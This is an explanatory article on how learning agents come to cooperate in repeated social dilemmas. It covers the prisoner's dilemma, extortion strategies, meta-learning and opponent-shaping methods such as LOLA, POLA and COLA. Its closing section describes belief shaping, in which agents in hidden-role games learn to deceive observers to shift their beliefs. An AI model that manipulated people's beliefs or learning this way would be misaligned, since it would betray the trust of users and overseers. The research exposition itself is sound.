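# Learning to cooperate: how artificial agents meta-learn reciprocity and punishment

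## Repeated dilemmas, reinforcement learning and learning to learn

Reinforcement learning is a way of training computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this together in the same environment. They may all share one goal, as in a team game, or one agent's gain may always be another's loss, as in chess. In most real interactions, the participants have some interests in common and some that conflict, as when two firms set prices for the same product or two countries decide how much to spend on arms.

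Social dilemmas belong to this middle ground. Each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. People often handle such situations through reciprocity, helping those who help them, and by punishing those who don't. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning usually learn neither and end up all acting selfishly. Since about 2017, researchers have looked for training methods that lead agents pursuing only their own reward to cooperate, including with partners they did not train with. Many of these methods use meta-learning, or learning how to learn, to train an agent to adapt to other agents, which may themselves be adapting.

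### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and receive points as follows, with the row player's points first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the co-player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, distinguish two temptations to defect: greed, the wish to exploit a cooperator, and fear, the wish to avoid being exploited while cooperating. The prisoner's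 dilemma contains both, while milder dilemmas contain only one. The payoffs also make steady cooperation the best the pair can do, because two rounds of mutual cooperation give each player 6 points, while taking turns at exploiting each other gives each only 5.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players meet repeatedly, so defecting in one round can reduce a player's rewards in later rounds. Whether it does depends on how the game ends. If both players know that there will be exactly 100 rounds, round 100 is an ordinary one-off dilemma and both defect. Round 99 then can't affect round 100, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists usually avoid this by leaving the end open. They multiply a reward t rounds ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s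 Dilemma* explains, it makes little mathematical difference whether one reads γ as impatience or as the probability that the game continues for another round. On the second reading, γ = 0.96 means an average game of 25 rounds.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions from what it has observed. The simplest interesting policies in the IPD are memory-one policies, which look back a single round. Five probabilities of cooperating describe such a policy completely: one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round. Some well-known policies look like this, with the player's own move written first:

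| Policy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Remembering only the previous round limits a player less than one might expect. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proved that against a memory-one player, any strategy with a longer memory does exactly as well as some strategy with a short one. The proof assumes that the memory-one player's policy is given. A long memory is much more useful to a player that must first work out whom it is facing, and several later methods depend on this.

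Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the co-player's previous move. It became famous in the early 1980s, when it won an IPD tournament to which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had invited experts to submit programs. It also won a second tournament, whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. But how well a policy does depends on which others enter, and in a close replication some twenty years later, tit-for-tat finished fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

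Suppose that the co-player plays tit-for-tat. Its next move depends only on one's own last move, so there are only three plans worth comparing:

- Cooperating forever earns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + ..., which equals 3/(1 − γ).
- Defecting forever earns 5 once and then 1 per round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ).
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − γ²).

Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation does at least as well as permanent defection once γ reaches 1/2. Deterring a player from alternating between defection and cooperation requires a higher γ, because cooperating every second round restores the opponent's cooperation, which the player can then exploit again. Steady cooperation matches alternation only if 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, or γ ≥ 2/3. At or above that value, no plan beats cooperating with a tit-for-tat player, and since tit-for-tat cooperates with itself, it is a best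 reply to itself. At γ = 0.96, steady cooperation earns 75 points, alternation about 64 and permanent defection 29.

### Too many equilibria

Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if γ is at least 2/3. Two unconditional defectors are in equilibrium at any γ, since cooperating with someone who always defects lowers a player's payoff for that round from 1 to 0.

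The repeated game has infinitely many other equilibria. Results of this kind are called folk theorems because game theorists knew them long before anyone published a proof. One version states that for any fraction between 0 and 1, some equilibrium has the players cooperating with each other in exactly that fraction of rounds. In the usual construction, both players follow a schedule of moves, and if either departs from it, the other defects forever after. Sufficiently patient players then have no reason to depart. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that different versions of the repeated game have the same abundance of equilibria. Knowing that a learning method converges to an equilibrium therefore tells us rather little, since the outcome could be anything from full cooperation to none.

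An equilibrium strategy can also prescribe bad moves after a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and each player's payoff alternates between 5 and 0 indefinitely. Letting the first defection pass is worth 3/(1 − γ) to the injured player and retaliating is worth 5/(1 − γ²), the same comparison as before. So whenever γ is above 2/3, where tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, a player facing another tit-for-tat player does worse by retaliating than by letting the defection pass. Tit-for-tat is therefore not subgame perfect, meaning that its instructions are not best replies in every situation that could arise.

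### Why naive learners usually defect

How do learning agents choose among all these equilibria? Many of them use policy gradients. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a policy π, which may be the five probabilities above or the millions of weights in a neural network. The agent plays a batch of games and then changes θ by a small step in this direction:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ (Rₜ − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

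Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the agent's action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. Rₜ is the discounted reward that followed, b is a baseline (roughly, the reward expected in that situation), and E is an average over games. The update makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely otherwise.

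The formula does not account for the co-players' own learning. An agent that uses it this way is a naive learner, meaning that it improves its own reward as if its co-players were a fixed part of the environment.

Suppose two naive learners start with all five probabilities at 1/2. Each learner's co-player then moves at random, whatever the learner does, so cooperating brings no future benefit. Cooperation earns an average of 1.5 points per round and defection earns 3, so both learners shift towards defection. Each then faces a co-player that defects more often, and against one that always defects, cooperation earns 0 and defection earns 1. Once both learners always defect, neither can gain by changing its strategy on its own.

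Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, ran this experiment 50 times with random starting policies and γ = 0.96. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator −3. Pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the score for mutual defection. The average was the same with exact gradients as with gradients estimated from sampled games, so noisy estimates do not explain their failure to cooperate.

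Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that two difficulties combine here. One is equilibrium selection, the problem of reaching a good equilibrium when bad ones are also available. The other is non-stationarity, which means that each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents in it keep changing. A naive learner responds to the co-player as it was in the last batch of games. It cannot take into account that rewarding or punishing the co-player now would change what the co-player learns next. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, still start from the same diagnosis.

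This tendency is strong but has exceptions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed Q-learning agents, which keep a table of each action's estimated long-run value in each situation and mostly take the action with the highest value. In their game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the co-player a benefit b. They proved that win-stay, lose-shift is a stable outcome of learning whenever γ is greater than c/(b − c), so with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, γ only has to exceed 1/2. In simulations the agents did learn it, even though unconditional defection was also stable. The agents updated from small batches of games, and random variation between batches sometimes moved a pair out of defection.

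Tit-for-tat fails Geng and colleagues' test, which requires the prescribed action to be strictly the best one in every situation. After a defection, tit-for-tat prescribes retaliation, but a patient agent facing a tit-for-tat player does better to cooperate. Naive learners can reach a kind of reciprocity, but whether they do depends on the algorithm, the discount factor and the amount of noise, so reliable cooperation requires more than naive learning.

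### Extortion

Naive learners have another weakness. They adapt to whatever the co-player does, so a co-player that refuses to adapt can set the terms.

Before 2012 most people who worked on the IPD assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split. Press and Dyson showed that some memory-one policies do. Their extortionate policies fix a relation between the two players' long-run average scores that holds whatever the co-player does. Write X for the extortioner's average and Y for the co-player's. With the standard payoffs, the relation is

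X − 1 = χ (Y − 1)

Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, so under the equation the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always χ times the co-player's gain, where χ is the extortion factor. The co-player can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's score even more. It does best by always cooperating, although the extortioner then gets the larger share of the gains.

For χ = 3, one such policy cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. Against someone who always cooperates, the only possible results are CC and DC, in which the extortioner exploits the cooperator. The extortioner moves from CC to DC with probability 2/13, or 4/26, and moves back with probability 7/26. In the long run the two moves are equally frequent, so the pair spends 7/11 of the rounds in CC and 4/11 in DC. The extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11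 = 41/11, about 3.73, and the cooperator averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, about 1.91. Their gains over 1 point are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of 3.

The same ratio holds for less obliging co-players:

| Co-player's behaviour | Extortioner's average | Co-player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

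A learner that changes its strategy only to increase its own reward moves down this table, and each step raises the extortioner's score more than the learner's. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortioner with χ = 5. In all ten runs they plotted, the learner became fully cooperative, which left the extortioner with 3.94 points per round and the learner with 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens, but they found no exception in a much larger number of trials.

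There are limits to what an extortioner can get. As χ grows, the co-player's best score falls towards 1, so it has less reason to cooperate. At χ = 1 the split is fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the policies in this family. Two extortioners with fixed policies do badly together because neither ever cooperates after DD, so they eventually get stuck there with 1 point each. A co-player that understands the situation can also refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores, in the hope of a better offer. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusal is useless if the extortioner will never change its policy.

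An extortioner with a fixed policy teaches a naive learner to cooperate without learning anything itself. This is a simple case of opponent shaping, which means acting to steer what a co-player learns. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents which learn to exploit learners can end up cooperating with each other, even though exploitation seems an unpromising route to fairness. The extortion example also shows why a high score with cooperative co-players is weak evidence that a policy is good. Evaluations should also measure the policy's exploitability, which is how much a co-player trained specifically against it can gain at its expense.

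### Learning to learn

No fixed response suits every co-player. A patient player should cooperate with tit-for-tat but defect against an unconditional defector. If it pursues only its own score, it should also defect against an unconditional cooperator. To do well against all three, it has to find out which one it is playing.

Adaptive Pavlov, which won the later tournament in which tit-for-tat came fourteenth, used hand-written rules to adapt to its co-player. It played tit-for-tat for six rounds, used the replies to classify its co-player, and then switched to the best response for that type. Because tit-for-tat never defects first, the program could not use these rounds to distinguish an unconditional cooperator from another tit-for-tat player. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it won because its designer had guessed correctly that few unconditional cooperators would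 enter.

Meta-learning replaces such hand-written rules with training in two loops. In the inner loop, the agent meets one task, here a single co-player, and adapts to it from limited experience. The outer loop repeats this with many co-players and gradually changes whatever governs the adaptation, so that the agent collects more reward over the whole inner loop. The outer loop may take millions of games, while the inner loop can last only a few moves. Methods differ in what the outer loop trains.

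The outer loop can train the parameters from which the inner loop starts learning. In model-agnostic meta-learning, the best-known example, the inner loop uses ordinary gradient learning to move the agent from parameters θ to θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ), where J is its expected reward against the current co-player and α is the step size. The outer loop then adjusts θ to make J(θ′) high. Because θ is chosen for how well the agent plays after the step, a good starting policy may itself play quite badly. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it might be a policy with no strong tendency either way, which a few games can shift towards steady cooperation or steady defection.

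Meta-learning can also train a network with a memory. The method RL² ("RL squared") uses a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step the network receives its latest observation, action and reward. It keeps its internal state for as long as it faces the same task, even across several episodes, while its weights stay fixed. Ordinary reinforcement learning in the outer loop trains the weights so that changes in the internal state adapt the agent to its task. The agent appears to explore, notice that its co-player retaliates, and become more cooperative. This is in-context learning, which means adapting to the observed history without changing any weights. The agent can adapt after a single surprising move, but its training determines which kinds of co-player it can handle. Large language models adapt to their input in a similar way.

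Finally, the outer loop can train the update rule itself, the formula that converts experience into weight changes. A designer would normally write this rule by hand, as with the policy gradient above. Here a search process generates candidate rules, trains agents with them, and keeps the rules whose agents do best. The result may be a small neural network or readable program code. Because the rule is not tied to one set of weights, researchers can try it in games not used in the search, though it may not work there.

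When the co-players in the inner loop are also learning, meta-learning addresses the problem that naive learners cannot solve. Meulemans and colleagues describe extending the inner loop over many episodes, with the co-players updating their policies between episodes. As long as the co-players' learning rules stay the same, their updates are a regular part of the environment, and the outer loop becomes an ordinary single-agent problem. An agent trained this way is learning-aware because its training takes the co-players' learning into account. The learning rules stay constant when one learning-aware agent trains among naive learners, but not when several learning-aware agents train together.

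### From single choices to simulated worlds

In the IPD, an agent cooperates by choosing a single action each round. Outside such games, cooperation takes a long series of actions, so an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas to capture this. These are simulated worlds in which policies can be sorted into cooperative and defecting ones, and the total rewards the policies earn by playing each other for whole episodes form a social dilemma.

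In Gathering, one of their two worlds, two agents collect apples that grow back after a while, and each can temporarily remove the other from the game by hitting it twice with a beam. Firing the beam earns no reward, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Agents that learned independently of each other became aggressive where apples were scarce and mostly left each other alone where they were plentiful. The other world, Wolfpack, rewards two wolves more for catching prey together than alone. Enlarging the agents' neural networks led to more defection in Gathering, where aiming the beam is the difficult skill, and to less in Wolfpack, where hunting together is the difficult skill. When the researchers reduced the two worlds to payoff tables, both could yield the same prisoner's dilemma, so the tables did not show this difference.

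More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, also defected more readily in both worlds. In Gathering this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, when the agent can collect apples without competition. In the tit-for-tat calculation, patience favoured cooperation, but there the co-player was already prepared to retaliate. Without such a co-player, patience can also make an agent a more effective aggressor.

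Later research often uses two other environments. The first, Coin Game, comes from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017). A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear in random places. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Foerster and colleagues used a version with one coin at a time, where a new coin appears when an agent takes the current one. A variant in *D3C* (2020), a paper on bringing self-interested learners closer to the best joint outcome, has a five-by-five grid, coins that appear independently of each other, and 500-step episodes.

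A rough calculation shows the dilemma. Suppose that half the coins are red, and that when both agents want a coin, each gets there first half the time. If both take only their own colour, each earns 1/2 point per coin on average. If both take everything, each earns 0, because the penalties cancel the gains. If one takes everything and the other only its own colour, the greedy agent earns 3/4 and the restrained one loses 1/4. From highest to lowest, these four payoffs correspond to the 5, 3, 1 and 0 of the prisoner's dilemma. The usual measure of cooperation is the share of the coins an agent picks up that are its own colour. Pairs of naive learners score about 50 per cent, which means that they take coins indiscriminately.

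In Clean Up, a group of agents share an orchard, and each earns 1 point for every apple it eats. Pollution builds up steadily in a nearby river. The dirtier the river, the more slowly the apples grow, and beyond a certain level of pollution none grow. An agent can go to the river and clear some of the pollution, but it earns nothing for this and can't eat apples while it is there. Each agent therefore earns more if others do the cleaning, but if they all leave it to others, the apples stop growing.

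Reciprocity is harder here than in Coin Game, where an agent can respond to a greedy player by taking its coins. A cleaner that stops working to punish one idle agent hurts the whole group, including the other cleaners. Some versions therefore give agents a second beam that fines any agent it hits or removes it from play for a while, so that they can punish a free rider without hurting the others.

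## LOLA: anticipating a co-player's next learning step

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, is a method for agents whose co-players are also learning. A LOLA agent predicts how its co-player will change its policy after the next batch of games, and calculates how its own policy affects that change. It then adjusts its own policy to steer the co-player's learning in a direction that increases its own reward. Foerster and colleagues, who introduced LOLA in 2017, knew of no earlier method in multi-agent reinforcement learning that tried to shape what other agents learn.

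### The update rule

Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policy parameters, V₁ and V₂ for their expected discounted rewards, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. A naive agent 1 follows the gradient ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to maximise the reward it will get after agent 2 has learned:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the step that a naive learner with step size η would take. It depends on θ₁, because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 plays. For a small step,

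V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Differentiating this with respect to θ₁ gives the ordinary gradient plus two more terms, one for each factor in the product. Foerster and colleagues kept the term that comes from agent 1's influence on Δθ₂ and dropped the other. A LOLA agent therefore moves in the direction

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

LOLA adds a shaping term, which multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy (∇₂V₁) by how agent 1 affects that change (∇₁∇₂V₂).

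### An example by hand

In a simplified IPD with the standard payoffs, agent 1 cooperates with probability r if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. At r = 1 this is tit-for-tat, apart from the opening move, and at r = 0 it is unconditional defection. Agent 2 ignores the past and cooperates with probability q. Both agents maximise their undiscounted average payoff per round.

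Agent 1 cooperates in a fraction rq of rounds, because agent 2 must have cooperated in the round before. Agent 2's moves in different rounds are independent, so the average payoffs are

V₁ = 1 + 4q − rq − rq²

V₂ = 1 + 4rq − q − rq²

Suppose that both probabilities start at 0.5:

| Quantity | Formula | Value at r = q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of r on agent 1's payoff | −q − q² | −0.75 |
| Effect of q on agent 1's payoff | 4 − r − 2rq | 3 |
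| Effect of q on agent 2's payoff | 4r − 1 − 2rq | 0.5 |
| Effect of r on agent 2's gradient | 4 − 2q | 3 |

A naive agent 1 responds only to the −0.75 and lowers r. Agent 2 cooperates a little more at first, since its own gradient is 0.5, but that gradient falls as r does. At q = 0.5 it turns negative once r drops below 1/3, and both agents then learn to defect.

For a LOLA agent, the shaping term adds η × 3 × 3 = 9η, which brings the total to −0.75 + 9η, so agent 1 becomes more reciprocal whenever η is greater than 1/12. But a step size just above 1/12 won't take it to tit-for-tat. At r = q = 0.9 the ordinary gradient is −1.71 and the shaping term is about 3.26η, so η has to exceed 0.53 for agent 1 to keep becoming more reciprocal. By then agent 2 cooperates most of the time, so reciprocating lowers agent 1's payoff more, and agent 1 has less to gain from shaping agent 2 further. In *COLA*,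 Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found a similar dependence in the full IPD. When they set the assumed step size to 0.03, every method they tried ended in mutual defection.

Predicting the co-player's step is not enough to produce this effect. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) contrasts LOLA with LookAhead, an older method that also predicts the step but treats it as given and looks for the best reply. LookAhead uses the term that LOLA drops. In the example that term is −2 × 0.5η = −η, so a LookAhead agent lowers r even faster than a naive learner, because it anticipates a more cooperative co-player and defecting against a cooperator is more rewarding.

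To encourage cooperation through shaping, agent 1 must also be able to make its move depend on what agent 2 did earlier. Suppose the agents play a single round, in which agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. Agent 1 still gains 4 − p per unit of q from agent 2's cooperation. Defecting gains agent 2 two points against a cooperator but only one against a defector, so the more agent 1 cooperates, the faster agent 2 learns to defect. ∇₁∇₂V₂ is therefore now −1, and the shaping term is −η(4 − p), which favours defection at every p. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, defecting gains agent 2 one point whatever agent 1 does, so the shaping term is zero.

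### The original experiments

Foerster and colleagues also trained pairs of LOLA agents in the IPD experiment where pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round. With exact gradients, the LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 that steady cooperation earns, and most learned something close to tit-for-tat. The reported probability of tit-for-tat play was 81 per cent for LOLA and 20.8 per cent for naive learning. The second figure is hard to reconcile with rewards that indicate almost constant defection, so the measure probably gives partial credit to strategies that only resemble tit-for-tat. With gradients estimated from sampled games, LOLA agents averaged −1.17 and the probability of tit-for-tat play fell to 66.4 per cent.

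The researchers also paired different kinds of learner. Second-order LOLA assumes that its co-player is itself a LOLA agent. The table gives the average reward per round of the agent named in each row:

| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

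Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises an agent's reward against every co-player in the table. The naive learner does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, but the LOLA agent takes the larger share of the gains, as an extortioner would. Looking one level deeper brings no advantage against LOLA, since the second-order agent gets −1.17 and an ordinary LOLA agent would get −1.04. This result is encouraging, but it covers only gradient-based learners. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary that searches more widely could exploit LOLA. Meulemans and colleagues later found that LOLA's cooperation also breaks down when it looks many steps ahead.

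LOLA played a round-robin tournament against four older learning algorithms, with each pair playing 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. It earned the highest average reward in the IPD but finished near the middle in matching pennies, a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

In Coin Game the agents were recurrent neural networks, and nobody can write down their expected rewards as a formula. The researchers therefore estimated ∇₁∇₂V₂ from sampled games:

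E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ² (Σ ∇₁ log π₁)(Σ ∇₂ log π₂)ᵀ ]

Here rₜ² is agent 2's reward at step t (the 2 is a label, not a square), and the inner sums run over both agents' actions up to that step. The estimate picks out combinations of the two agents' actions that tend to come before high rewards for agent 2. Over ten runs, about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour, compared with about half for naive learners.

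*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Coin Game result can't be reproduced because of bugs in the original code. One bug always gave the coin to the red agent when both agents reached it together. In the corrected version, LOLA agents quickly learned to take every coin. The comparison isn't exact, since Zhao and colleagues also used larger networks, shorter episodes and a different gradient estimator. They did reproduce the IPD result, so the evidence for LOLA is much stronger there.

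Their estimator was DiCE, which Foerster and co-authors published in 2018. It multiplies each reward by exp(τ − τ̄), where τ is the summed log-probability of the actions so far and τ̄ is the same number treated as a constant. The factor always equals 1, so it leaves the reward unchanged. But differentiating it once gives the log-probability terms that a policy gradient needs, and differentiating it again gives the second-order terms. Standard software can then differentiate through the co-player's learning step, so researchers don't have to derive each term by hand.

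### The same policy with different weights

The agents in these experiments could read their co-player's parameters directly, which is unrealistic for agents with separate owners. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent watches its co-player's actions, fits a model policy that makes those actions as likely as possible, and uses the model's parameters in place of the real ones. In Coin Game, the share of own-colour coins fell from about 80 to about 60 per cent with this version, partly because neural networks with different weights can behave identically. Reordering the units in a layer, for instance, changes nothing about what the network does.

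Zhao and colleagues found that this ambiguity matters even when agents can see each other's parameters. They started two networks with the same architecture and policy but different weights, and a single LOLA update gave them very different policies. This happened because LOLA measures the size of a step in the parameters, and equal steps can have unequal effects on behaviour.

To find out how much this affects what agents learn, they trained memory-one agents in three ways. Some agents stored the five cooperation probabilities in a table, with one parameter for each, and some used a neural network. Others used a table whose parameters the researchers had mixed by an invertible linear transformation, which kept every policy available. The payoffs were equivalent to those of Foerster and colleagues. The numbers below are probabilities of cooperating after training, averaged over 20 runs. Each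 pair of moves lists the agent's own move first. POLA is the repair that Zhao and colleagues proposed.

| Method and policy format | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, transformed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| POLA, table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
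| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| POLA, transformed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

LOLA learns perfect tit-for-tat when its policy is stored in a plain table, but with the transformed table it learns a policy of cooperating only after being exploited, which is close to the worst policy it could learn. Neural networks do better when cooperation is more profitable, but in the ordinary dilemma LOLA's success depends heavily on how the designer stores the policy.

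POLA, short for proximal LOLA, measures steps by how much they change behaviour. Agent 1 looks for the policy that maximises its reward after agent 2 has learned, minus a penalty for changing its own action probabilities. It assumes that agent 2 solves a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues proved that if these problems have unique solutions, agents that behave the same before an update also behave the same after it. Solving the problems exactly is usually impractical, so in larger games POLA takes up to 200 small gradient steps for each update. As the table shows, this approximation still depends somewhat on the format.

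In an IPD where agents had recurrent networks that could store the whole game, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against an unconditional defector, while LOLA agents often ended in mutual defection. In Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative reward, and did nearly as well when they had to infer their co-player's policy from its actions. POLA is computationally demanding, with one Coin Game run taking about a day on a single graphics processor. Zhao and colleagues also warn that reciprocity is not always desirable, because pricing algorithms that learned it would in effect be colluding.

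### When both agents try to shape

A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong. The tandem game shows how this can hurt them. Player 1 picks a number x and player 2 picks a number y. Player 1 loses (x + y)² − 2x and player 2 loses (x + y)² − 2y, so each wants a high number for itself and a moderate total. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and if they choose equal numbers, each loses 0. Each LOLA agent, however, expects that if it raises its own number, the other will lower theirs. Both therefore raise their numbers, and with η = 0.1 the update rule above settles at x + y = 1.25, where each loses about 0.31.

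Alistair Letcher, Foerster and three co-authors proposed a correction in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018). They multiply the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, which gives LookAhead at p = 0 and LOLA at p = 1. The algorithm keeps p at 1 when the shaping term doesn't oppose the LookAhead direction. Otherwise it lowers p until the combined update no longer opposes that direction, so that learning can stop only where the ordinary gradients are zero. It also shrinks p near such points, which ensures convergence once the agents are close to a stable one. These changes prevent the failure in the tandem game, but each agent still models its co-player incorrectly.

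One could instead correct the picture, by building agents that expect LOLA agents, then agents that expect those, and so on. Willi and colleagues showed that this can fail even in the tandem game, where at a step size of 1 the predicted updates grow without limit. Their method, COLA (consistent LOLA), looks directly for a pair of update rules f₁ and f₂ that are correct about each other:

f₁ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

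f₂ = α ∇₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

Two neural networks represent the rules, and training reduces the difference between the two sides of each equation over many randomly chosen pairs of policies. In the IPD with a step size of 1, COLA agents learned a noisy variant of tit-for-tat and earned close to the best possible total. In an ultimatum game, where one player offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, COLA was the only method tested that reliably reached the even split at a large step size.

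Researchers had suspected that LOLA's false assumption caused its failure in the tandem game. Willi and colleagues proved that removing the assumption is not enough, because consistent update rules can also move agents away from the stable outcomes that naive learners would find. Even agents that correctly predict each other's learning steps can apparently try too hard to influence each other.

Cooijmans and colleagues point out that LOLA also assumes the agent itself doesn't change while it looks ahead to the co-player's learning. Their method, Meta-Value Learning, trains a network to estimate the discounted sum of rewards over all future learning steps of both agents, and each agent follows the gradient of that estimate. This removes both false assumptions but doesn't guarantee fair outcomes. In a tournament of repeated games, its agents practised extortion in the IPD.

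### Shaping beliefs

These repairs still need most of the information that LOLA needs. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) notes that Stable Opponent Shaping, COLA and POLA all require the co-player's payoffs, its learning rule, and either its parameters or, in one version of POLA, a model fitted to the co-player's actions. They also use second derivatives, which take a lot of computation to calculate for large networks, although a later method, Advantage Alignment, avoids them.

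*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) shapes a co-player's beliefs instead of its parameters. The paper studies games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, where two spies try to sabotage missions without the three loyal players identifying them. Each observer assigns a probability to every role the shaping agent might have, and the model updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action. Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be a spy or loyal. If a spy would vote a certain way 80 per cent of the time and a loyal player 40 per cent, seeing that vote raises the probability that the player is a spy to 2/3.

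Because the agent's policy determines how likely each action is for each role, one can differentiate the observers' future beliefs with respect to the policy's parameters. A separate network estimates the agent's expected reward given what the observers believe. The agent then adjusts its policy to shift the observers' beliefs, one or more updates ahead, towards those that benefit it. Whether the agent deceives or is open depends on the game's rewards, as the method doesn't specify either.

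Sane and colleagues proved that LOLA has the same mathematical structure. In both cases, a co-player's behaviour depends on an internal state whose changes the agent can influence. In LOLA the state is the co-player's parameters, which change by a gradient step, whereas here it is a belief, which changes by Bayes' rule. A belief over a few roles can be represented with only a few numbers, so an agent can track several observers at once. The co-players need not reason by Bayes' rule, but the method will work poorly if their beliefs change very differently.

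The researchers compared belief shaping with ordinary reinforcement learning and with an earlier method that always rewards deception. Besides Avalon, they used Rescue-the-General, in which one team hunts a general whom another is trying to save, and a four-player Coin Game with hidden roles. The results below are for the shaping agent, with standard errors:

| Method | Avalon, win rate | Rescue-the-General, win rate | Coin Game, return |
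|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| Fixed reward for deception | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| Belief shaping, 1 update ahead | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| Belief shaping, 3 updates ahead | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| Belief shaping, 5 updates ahead | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |

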